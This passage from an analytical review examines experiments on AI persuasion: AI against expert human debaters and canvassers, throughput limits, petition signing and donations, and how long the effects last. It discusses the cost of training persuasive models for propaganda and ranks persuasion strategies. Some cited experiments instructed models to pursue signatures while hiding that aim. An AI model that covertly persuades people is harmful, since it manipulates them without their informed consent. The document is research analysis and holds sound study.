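The data are a larger obstacle than the computing. The team has not released the conversations, so another group would have to collect its own and measure participants' opinions before and after each one. Persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them would take about 8,400 hours of participants' time. Paying participants an assumed £10 an hour would cost £84,000, not including the surveys and the models. A government or a well-funded campaign could easily afford this, but a lone extremist probably could not. Fewer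 conversations might be enough, though the researchers do not report how the reward model's performance depends on the amount of training data.

Some organizations already have their own conversations to train on. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) describes reward-based training of a model to negotiate prices, and reports that the improvement carried over to real conversations with customers. A business like that can see whether each negotiation succeeded without paying anyone to take a survey. A propagandist has no such record of people's political opinions, and would have to measure them or rely on a cruder signal, such as whether people keep replying.

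The gain from this effort is also modest. Llama3.1-8B achieved 8.97 pp with the reward model and 5.93 pp with no persuasion training. A one-paragraph prompt telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 pp over a bare instruction to be persuasive, about as much as the reward model added to the Llama models. Someone with little money would do better to start with a good open model and a good prompt. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen1.5-72B, which anyone can download, achieved 8.68 pp in Study 1 without persuasion training, although it needs far more computing power than a laptop has.

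These costs protect against misuse only while each group has to pay them itself. Once someone publishes a good reward model, others can use it with a small model without collecting any data.

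## AI against expert human persuaders

AI systems changed people's opinions more than any group of human persuaders in the expert-human study, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead ranged from 4.1 percentage points over debaters who had trained against it to 8.2 points over members of the public. When they made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a person, it did no better than the trained debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, although the experiments do not show why writing more helps.

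The researchers revised the study in November 2026 and changed its title from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* to one that limits the claim to text-based dialogue. They also added the September follow-up and cited research on information overload and on how people respond to the number of arguments rather than their quality. The main estimates from Studies 1 to 3, which measured opinions, stayed the same.

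### How the conversations worked

Each persuadee first answered three questions about how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Every position included a drawback. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money and means having an unelected head of state. Others covered assisted suicide, immigration, the state pension age and a social media ban for under-16s.

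A web application then randomly assigned the persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group that chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The human persuaders logged on during set four-hour periods when the AI models were also available, so each arriving persuadee could be assigned to either. The two sides alternated for at most ten turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second. The median conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards the persuadee rated the same position again.

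Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a person or a machine. Many could probably guess, since the AI sent replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly. Guessing may not have affected the results much, because earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though not every model took part in every study. All had instructions to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study. In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark names the two Claude models as the strongest persuaders. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer.

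To estimate each group's persuasive effect, the researchers compared persuadees' final opinions, adjusting for their starting opinions, the issue and how many conversations they had already had. The model also accounted for similarities between conversations that shared a persuader or a persuadee. Otherwise, 20 conversations with one gifted debater would count as 20 independent pieces of evidence about debaters in general.

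### Who the human persuaders were

The researchers wanted to give people the best chance of winning, so they offered most groups time to prepare and large prizes.

| Group | Persuaders | Preparation | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (Study 1) | 132 | None | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% |
| Tournament winners (Study 1) | 87 | 4 days' notice; about 3 hours of practice conversations, including the tournament | £24 an hour; prizes of £250 to £1,000 for the top four; bonus of about £8 per conversation |
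| Elite debaters (Study 1) | 56 | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice; chose the issues | £30 an hour; same prizes; bonus of about £8.50 per conversation |
| Coached debaters (Study 2) | 43 of the 56 | About 6 weeks' notice and 16 hours of paid preparation in total; 7 hours of practice | £30 an hour; same prizes; bonus of about £10 per conversation |
| Professional canvassers (Study 3) | 19 | 7 days' notice; careers with a median of about 10,000 conversations | £140 an hour; same prizes |

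For each conversation, persuaders earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone who moved opinion half as far as the AI would earn £7.50.

The tournament was designed to find the most persuasive members of the public. The idea came from forecasting research, in which a small group of "superforecasters" consistently outperforms everyone else. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees. After each round, the researchers advanced the workers with the highest estimated persuasive ability. They invited roughly the top tenth to Study 1, and 87 took part.

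All the elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 11 were continental champions. They had competed for 8.9 years on average. They voted on the ten policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and every other group had to use the same ten. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, whose canvassers also took part in a separate experiment on charitable donations.

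These people are experts, but in activities that differ from the task. Debaters train to win over judges in a formal contest, and the canvassers' experience was in fundraising. No group consisted of people who persuade strangers by text for a living, such as online sales staff, so the study does not show how the AI would fare against them.

### AI's lead over each group

| Group | Persuasive effect in pp (95% interval) | AI's lead in pp (95% interval) |
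|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners moved opinion about one and a half times as far as random laypeople, but they were also better paid and had more practice, so talent may not explain the whole gap. The canvassers did about as well as the tournament winners, despite their experience of thousands of conversations.

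Four of the leads in the last column compare a human group with the AI's average effect across all three studies, about 12.9 pp. The lead over coached debaters compares them only with the AI in Study 2, where it did somewhat better. The AI's lead over uncoached debaters, compared only with the AI in Study 1, was 6.0 pp. Coaching was therefore associated with a fall in the AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 pp, a larger change than the table shows.

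Because an average can hide a few exceptional people, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each persuader in Studies 1 and 2. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 pp, below the AI's average of 13.9 pp in those studies. This evidence is weaker than it appears because each debater had only about 20 conversations per study, too few to measure one person precisely. The statistical method therefore pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, so strongly that the highest is just 0.2 pp above the average for coached debaters.

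When the researchers repeated the analysis without that adjustment, three persuaders' estimates were above the AI's at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If every persuader were exactly as good as the AI, chance would produce about 16. This is good evidence that there is no large group of people who can match the AI, but one or two such people could easily have gone undetected.

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was smaller among people who already agreed more, falling from 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement to 3.7 pp at the 75th. These people had less room to move up the 100-point scale, which probably explains some of the difference. The lead was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 pp, against 7.0 pp among those who knew less).

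### Coaching the debaters

People have become better at board games by playing against or studying a superior AI. If the same happened in persuasion, the AI's lead might shrink as people copied its methods. To test this, the researchers built a coaching tool for Study 2 and invited the debaters back.

The tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read the instructions it had received. They could reread their conversations from Study 1, each marked with how far the persuadee's opinion had moved. They could also pick any moment in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place. The 43 debaters who returned used the tool in two four-hour sessions and then argued the same issues again under the same incentives.

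Their messages became 19% longer (about 10 words), and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (54% more). But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points (−0.5 to 2.5), which is not statistically significant.

The study had no group of debaters who returned without coaching, so the small gain could have come from the tool, from further practice, or from the most committed debaters being the most likely to return. The interval is consistent with a useful improvement of about two points, but it rules out the possibility that eight hours of coaching closed a six-point gap.

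### Holding the AI to a human pace

In Study 1, the elite debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each one. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. Over seven replies, the AI would write about 2,000 words and a debater fewer than 400. The researchers call the rate at which a persuader produces text "throughput".

Study 2 included a version of the AI limited to human throughput, called Constrained AI. It waited before sending each message, drawing each delay at random from a truncated normal distribution centred on 92 seconds so that its timing varied as a person's would.

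Length was harder to control. When the researchers told the models to keep messages near a given length, some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore changed the instruction every day, so that each model's average over the whole experiment would match the debaters':

ℓₜ = (E − pₜ × Mₜ) ÷ (1 − pₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the message length the model is instructed to aim for on day t, and E is the debaters' average message length. Mₜ is the average length of the model's messages so far, and pₜ is the share of the planned conversations already collected. The formula gives the length the remaining messages need for the final average to equal E.

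Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. The new target for the remaining 60% is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If the model meets this target, its final average will be 51 words. If it instead averages 50 words over the next 30% of conversations, the target falls to 40.

This method matches the average message length but not the length of each message. A model that tended to write too much would have sent longer messages early in the experiment and shorter ones later, so some persuadees would have faced an AI wordier than the debaters and others a terser one. This matters little when comparing averages.

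When limited to human message length and speed, the AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). This Constrained AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unconstrained AI in the same study (2.8 to 5.5). Persuadees were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so the researchers can be confident that the constraint caused the drop.

In *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a former competitive debater notes that the AI beats elite debaters when both have equal time, but not when both have equal speed and message length, and calls the picture mixed. People can reasonably disagree about which contest is fair. The equal-time result is more relevant to misuse, because nobody running a persuasion campaign would slow the AI down. The result with equal speed and message length is more useful for explaining the AI's advantage,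 because it suggests that, word for word, the AI does not argue much better than a champion debater.

### Whether facts explain the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it can write more in the same time, which lets it put more facts into a conversation. They counted fact-checkable claims with an automated system that extracts each claim and checks it by searching the web. The constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

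They then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect across 13 conditions (the human groups and AI versions in Studies 1 and 2). Differences in the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was equally close among the human groups alone, but there were only four.

This close fit is between averages, so it is weak evidence of how well the number of claims predicts the outcome of a single conversation. Conditions with more claims also had longer messages and usually faster replies, either of which could have produced the same pattern.

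The persuadees' ratings of their partners are a second kind of evidence. Constraining the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of how well people felt understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5. As the researchers expected, the informational ratings fell most. But ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell by more than half as much, so the constraint also made the conversation less pleasant, which could have weakened persuasion by itself.

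The results for the coached debaters are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, that the number of claims decides who is more persuasive. Their increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to about four and a half. Constrained AI made about 12, in slightly shorter messages, and was no more persuasive.

The researchers' own regression weakly supports this. At the same number of claims, people were 0.9 pp less persuasive than AI when Constrained AI was left out (−3.0 to 1.1) and 1.4 pp more persuasive when it was included (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is statistically significant, so the number of claims may account for much of the AI's lead. But the second estimate is slight evidence that debaters are more persuasive per claim than the AI.

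The study would have needed more versions of the AI to separate the possible causes, because the constraint changed length and delay together. The researchers did not test long replies that arrive slowly or short ones that arrive at once. At 92 seconds per reply, a persuadee spends nearly 11 minutes of a seven-turn conversation waiting, and may start doing something else. An instruction to be brief can also change the content of a model's replies, for instance by making it drop examples or its answer to an objection. A version with long messages but few facts would test the researchers' theory most directly.

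How worrying this result is depends on why the AI's claims persuade people. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who argues that fact-based persuasion is "good news for human reasonableness". He is right if people weigh the facts and the facts are true. But if a long list of claims impresses people whatever it contains, the AI is benefiting from a weakness in how they judge arguments. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities, and the accuracy of the AI's claims varied widely between models.

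### What text chat with a stranger leaves out

Typing slows people more than it slows an AI. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, including the time to read the last message and think, whereas people usually speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, a debater could say several times as much and an AI would have to slow down for the listener to follow, so much of the AI's throughput advantage should disappear. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that people might be more persuasive in speech or face to face. They also cite recent experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive in video than in text, so rapport may matter less than canvassers hope.

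The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text. This limited the experiment to live conversation, but a campaign worker typing to voters would normally have ready-made answers to common objections. Since throughput seems to matter so much, letting the debaters paste might have narrowed the gap considerably.

The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were strangers who were paid to take part and met only once. Some of the most effective human persuasion may depend on the reputation that a friend, a doctor or a union representative has with the listener, and no debater in the study could draw on that kind of reputation.

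Persuadees in Studies 1 to 3 could take part up to five times. By the fifth conversation, a persuadee would know the format and might have talked to both AI and human persuaders. The researchers adjusted for the number of previous conversations and checked that repeat participation did not drive the results.

Dropouts could also have biased the comparison. About 4% to 5% of matched persuadees never gave a final opinion, and in Studies 1 and 2 more people dropped out of the human groups than out of the AI or control groups. The researchers recalculated the AI's lead under the most unfavourable assumptions about who had left, a method called Lee bounds, and the AI was still ahead.

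### Debates scored by judges

Formal debates give a less one-sided picture. In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system built for debating, argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former European champion. According to the former debater's essay, audience support for the machine's side fell from 79% to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. Yet 58% of the audience thought the machine had provided the more enriching content, and only 20% chose Natarajan. The essay attributes this to Natarajan using fewer facts but framing them more convincingly.

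Language models have since caught up with experienced debaters in this format, though a recent test did not find them clearly better. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 405B debate 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five independent raters read each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored the speakers on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. Raters generally scored it higher than people on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

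One reason the result differs from that of the expert-human study is the model, Llama 3.1 405B, which is older than most of the systems in that study. In the *Science* study, a version of it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. With only 100 debates, a win rate near 50% could also reflect a modest advantage for either side.

The format probably matters too. A judge reads both sides, and an opponent can expose a weak claim or point out what the AI has ignored. In the expert-human study, the person being persuaded heard only one side and had to think of any objections alone, often while facing 300 words at a time. Elections and public campaigns usually fall between the two, since voters hear rival arguments but rarely in the same conversation.

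Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own views tended to shift towards whichever side they named the winner, whether that was the model or the person. But raters may have picked that side because they had come to agree with it.

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) criticizes earlier work for using simplified debates with little evidence and a lay audience. It uses American competitive policy debate instead, in which teams draw on a large body of published evidence. That format would suit the newer models, which are good at producing facts, but they would also face an expert opponent who had time to prepare a reply.

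## From opinions to actions

The 0 to 100 scale measures what people say they think. In the political-action study, AISI's researchers also measured what people did. After talking with a persuasive AI model, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely than a control group to sign a real petition in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not lead the most people to sign. Experiments that measure only opinion may therefore misidentify which methods of persuasion are best at getting people to act.

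### Why a rating may not predict an action

People can report a change of opinion just by moving a slider from 50 to 60, but signing a petition requires a name and an email address, and donating to charity requires money. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which compares donation appeals by language models and by people, describes giving as "costly" behaviour that goes beyond the "cheap talk" of stating an attitude.

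Average opinion change can also miss the people most likely to act. Suppose one chatbot talks to ten opponents of a petition and moves each of them from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale of support. Probably none of them sign, because people at 40 still disagree. Another chatbot talks to ten supporters, and three of them sign even though all ten stay at 90.

Researchers who want to measure behaviour online have to give participants something real to do on the screen. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, used donations to measure a chatbot's persuasiveness, and found that the identity people attributed to the chatbot affected donations. Giebler, Giesseke and colleagues (2025), in *Mobilizing Europe’s citizens to take action on migration and climate change*, included a choice about supporting petitions in an election survey in 27 countries. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta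 Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recorded whether people chose a sponsored product, and whether they kept it when they could have taken $1 instead.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They asked participants for a commitment in principle, such as interest in a petition, and then for money, in one case for a fictitious non-profit. Inventing a non-profit avoids sending participants' money to a real cause. It also means there are no existing supporters, a group that turned out to matter in the AISI experiments.

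### The two petition experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues used ten real petitions from real organizations across two experiments, with eight in each and six appearing in both. The Electoral Reform Society called for seats in parliament to match votes, Compassion in World Farming wanted to end suffering for mother pigs, and Refugee Action wanted people seeking asylum to be allowed to work. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a petition. About a fifth of participants were in the control group, which talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or fluoride.

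The researchers instructed the persuasive models to get people to sign the petition without revealing this aim. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. Participants then rated their support for the petition and the organization on seven-point scales, as they had at the start, and chose whether to sign. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization. They could quit at any point, and the researchers counted only people who finished every step.

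Study 1 had 8,000 participants and five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model was prompted to argue with facts about the issue, argue with facts about the organization, or follow an instruction drawn at random from a pool of 200. The study also measured three other behaviours. Participants had a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give any part of it to the organization. They could also earn the organization 3p each time they clicked on the screen, up to 100 clicks. At the end they could leave the money they had raised with that organization or switch it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

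Study 2 had 9,950 participants, four models and eight persuasion strategies. The researchers replaced two of the petitions with ones on economic inequality and care for disabled children, which polls showed were prominent public concerns. Besides deciding whether to sign, participants chose whether a 25p donation should go to the organization, to GiveWell or to neither.

| Outcome | Study 1 | Study 2 |
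|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Kept the charity money with the organization (Study 1) or sent it there (Study 2) | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus given | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money (maximum 100) | +2.3 | not measured |

The effect on signing is large, at one extra signature for every eight conversations in Study 1 and every five in Study 2. The researchers reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions and found that the effects of the AI conversations matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messaging, although those experiments varied widely.

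The other effects in Study 1 were weaker when people had to give up money or effort. Participants gave the organization an average of 8p more from their own bonus. The extra 2.3 clicks were worth about 7p, and that effect was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded the child poverty petition. Keeping the donation with the organization cost participants nothing, since the money went to charity either way.

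Better strategies explain only part of why the effect on petition signing was larger in Study 2. The prompt to argue with facts about the issue was used in both studies, and its effect rose from about 12 to 16 percentage points. So something else must also have changed, perhaps the models, the petitions or the sample.

### Opinion and action did not move together

The researchers then asked whether the conditions that changed opinion most also produced the most signatures. Study 1 had 15 persuasive conditions, since it tested five models with three kinds of prompt each. Across those conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in Study 2, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

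The correlation is across methods, not people. It shows only that how well a method changed opinions did little to predict how well it got signatures. The conversations raised both support and signing on average, and people whose support rose may well have been more likely to sign.

Study 1 has only 15 data points and Study 2 only eight, too few to rule out a relationship. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in Study 1 and from −0.6 to 0.8 in Study 2. Random error in each condition's estimate also pulls the correlation towards zero. The researchers' phrase "no evidence of a correlation" is therefore a better description than "uncorrelated", which they also use.

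The results on information are stronger evidence that the effects on opinions and on actions come about differently. In Study 1, arguing with facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but both raised signing by similar amounts, about 12 pp and 13 pp. In Study 2, facts about the issue were again among the best ways to change opinion, but they raised signing by 16.2 pp, the least of the eight strategies. The other seven averaged about 20 pp.

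Conditions in which participants said they learned more also had larger effects on support (correlations of 0.87 in Study 1 and 0.85 in Study 2), but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance for Study 1, but they preregistered them for Study 2 and got the same result.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation from political science, which distinguishes persuading people from mobilizing them. In an exploratory analysis of their data, the effects on opinion came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on behaviour came mainly from people who did. Supporters need a reason to act now more than another fact about the issue. The researchers also checked whether the pattern arose because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale and had no room to move, and concluded that it did not.

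Every persuasive model was trying to get a signature, so any change of opinion was a by-product. Models instructed to change opinions might have produced a closer link between changes of opinion and signing.

These findings mean that the advantage of arguing with facts in the *Science* study and the AI's lead over expert debaters, which both concern opinion, may not hold when the aim is to get people to act.

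### Which strategies got more signatures

The researchers took the eight strategies in Study 2 from existing research on persuasion and wrote a separate prompt for each.

| Strategy | What the model tries to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the others | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how they will act | +21.2 pp |
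| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to an explicit pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Emotional activation | Evoke empathy and outrage with vivid images | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
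| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Issue information | Give facts and evidence about the issue | +16.2 pp |

The strategies were not all equally effective. If they had been, differences this large would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand experiments. Their exact order is much less certain, because with about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on the difference between any two is roughly ±4 pp. The combined strategy's 7.5 pp lead over issue information exceeds this margin, although comparing the best of eight strategies with the worst tends to exaggerate the gap. Its 2.5 pp lead over implementation intentions could easily be due to chance.

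The choice of strategy mattered far more for opinion than for signing. Effects on opinion ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not statistically significant. For signing, even the weakest strategy achieved about two thirds of the effect of the best. A better prompt would bring a campaign some additional signatures, but most of the effect came from having the conversation.

### Raising money against professional canvassers

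The last experiment in the expert-human study compared AI with professional fundraisers on a task close to their usual work. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The firm's staff had already trailed the AI at changing opinions. The median conversation lasted five turns and ten minutes.

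Hackenburg and colleagues chose Save the Children to suit the canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI to use the impact information strategy, which means giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. That strategy had not been among the top three for getting signatures, so a different prompt might have done even better.

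The AI raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21.3p compared with the control group (95% interval 16.6p to 26.0p), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p (1.5p to 11.6p). Over 1,000 conversations, the AI would raise an extra £213 and the canvassers an extra £66.

The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is the ratio of these two gains (21.3 ÷ 6.6 = 3.2), not the ratio of the total amounts people gave. If the control group had given a hypothetical 30p each, the canvassers' group would have given 36.6p and the AI's group 51.3p, which is 1.4 times as much. The ratio is also uncertain, because the canvassers' true gain could plausibly be under 2p or over 11p. The control group had only 341 people, which adds to the uncertainty in both gains.

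The gap between the AI and the canvassers, 14.7p by subtraction, is a more useful figure. In the June version of the study, the gains were 17.2p for the AI and 6.4p for the canvassers, a gap of 10.8p (6.4 to 15.1), so that version described the AI as nearly three times as effective. The AI has a clear lead in both versions, but the size of that lead is less certain.

According to the June version, the AI persuaded a larger share of people to donate than the canvassers did, by 6.0 percentage points, and its donors gave 12.9p more on average. The second comparison is weaker because it includes only people who chose to donate. Although people were randomly assigned to talk with the AI, the two groups of donors may have differed in other ways.

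Persuadees also rated their partner on the seven single strategies from the petition experiment. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although it had instructions to use only one, impact information. Its largest leads were for helping people plan how to act (15.0 points) and building up commitment (12.6), followed by impact information (10.3). The ratings do not show which strategy raised the money, because people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it more highly, and these persuadees also found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable.

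Giving rose far more here than in the petition experiment, where people gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus. The model, the charity and the bonus differed between the two experiments, but so did the goal. In the petition experiment, the models' goal was to get a signature, and the donations were a side effect.

### How much was at stake

Participants in the donation experiment could give at most £1, and the money was a bonus from the researchers. By comparison, AppcoUK's donors to Save the Children had given an average of £36.50 each. Someone who gives away 50p of a bonus might refuse to set up a monthly payment from a bank account. When the researchers offered a new bonus months later, they could no longer detect an effect on giving.

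Save the Children is a well-known charity with a cause few people oppose, so the experiment does not show whether AI could raise money for an unfamiliar or divisive one. The petitions covered more contentious subjects, such as asylum and facial recognition, and the signatures were real. But signing takes a minute and commits a person to little more than receiving some emails. Hackenburg and colleagues call these behaviours relatively low-cost and suggest testing higher-stakes ones such as vaccination.

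All the participants were paid survey-takers in the UK, so they may be unusually willing to follow on-screen requests. The results also can't be assumed to hold in other countries. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between the US, the UK and India, and between conversations about public policy, finance and health.

### Were participants obliging the researchers?

Participants who have just heard an AI praise a petition can guess what the researchers hope they will do, but a control group that discussed recycling gets no such hint. If participants want to be helpful, the persuasion group could sign or donate more without having been persuaded, and the measured effects would be too large.

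The results of Study 1 partly fit the worry that participants only wanted to seem agreeable. Effects were larger for keeping a donation in place, which was free, than for giving up part of a bonus. But real persuasion would also be weaker where acting costs more, so the results do not show how much of the effect was real persuasion. The signing procedure offers some protection, because the researchers would not count a signature if a participant said yes to seem agreeable and then abandoned the form.

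A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the AI's lead over the canvassers. Participants in both groups heard an appeal for the same charity and then faced the same choice, so they had much the same hint about what the researchers wanted. But a wish to please could have inflated both groups' gains over the control group.

The most direct evidence comes from an independent experiment on opinions, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,500 UK adults through Prolific to discuss policy issues with a chatbot that used the same fact-based prompt as the *Science* study. They chose 60 issues from that study on which persuasion had worked relatively well. Some participants first saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.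 If people were mainly trying to give the desired answer, the card should have increased the effect, because it showed them what that answer was.

Showing people the instructions halved the shift in opinion, from 12.6 points among those who saw no notice to 6.3. A label saying only that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference, with a shift of 13.1 points. The smaller shift among people who saw the instructions counts against the worry that participants simply move towards whatever position they think the study favours. It does not rule out subtler versions of that worry, since some participants may have taken being shown the instructions as a hint that the researchers wanted them to resist.

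The result may also differ for actions. In the shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, labelling products as sponsored and warning people about the promotion cut the share who chose a sponsored product by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Choosing a product differs from donating money or signing a petition, so a better test would show people the AI's instructions before it asks them to donate or sign.

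## Do the effects last, and would they occur outside a survey?

Most of the opinion change AISI measured faded within months, but some lasted. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the expert-human study, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The size of the effects outside a survey is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many people would choose to discuss politics with an AI. When one team advertised such a conversation on social media and offered a dollar for it, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement took part.

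### How much of the effect remained

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants one month after Study 1 and found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

The follow-up to the expert-human study came longer after the conversations. In September 2026, the researchers invited all the persuadees to answer again. Of the 4,055 people in the three studies of opinion, 2,782 (about 69%) did. The median gap was ten months in Studies 1 and 2 and five months in Study 3.

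Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9), which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4).

People from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could again give part of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these new donations. The gap between them had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p (−2.2p to 5.0p).

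The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the main experiments, which left them less freedom to search for a favourable result. However, the AI's remaining effect is small and the lower end of its interval is close to zero, so this finding would be the first to disappear if a different reasonable analysis gave a slightly lower estimate.

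A third measurement comes from outside AISI. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had 5,198 Americans talk with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about immigration, watch a three-minute video of a teacher arguing the same case, or watch an unrelated video. Five weeks later, 3,412 of them took a follow-up survey.

| Experiment | Persuader | Time since persuasion | Share of the effect remaining |
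|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* study | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Expert-human study | Several AI models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Expert-human study | Human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

These shares are only roughly comparable, because the experiments used different models, issues and questions. Even within one experiment, the share of an effect that lasts can depend on the measure used. Chen and colleagues' 57% comes from an average of three questions about immigrants and college costs. On one of them, whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition fees, the share of people in favour rose by about 13 points at first and was still up by about 5 points a month later, 38% of the original gain.

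Together, the AISI figures suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. If it kept shrinking to 42% of its size each month, only about 1% would remain after five months. The expert-human study found that 14% remained, and even the low end of its interval implies 3%. The slower decline could also be due to that study's newer models or its ten issues.

The 14% and 5% count against one reason for expecting AI persuasion to fade faster than human persuasion. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much scrutiny tend not to last, and a person facing 300 words at a time has little chance to scrutinize what they read. The figures do not show that AI persuasion lasts better, because the human figure is too uncertain.

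Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. That is a fair point about the 1.9 pp that remained, but it does not show how much of the other 11 pp was real persuasion that wore off.

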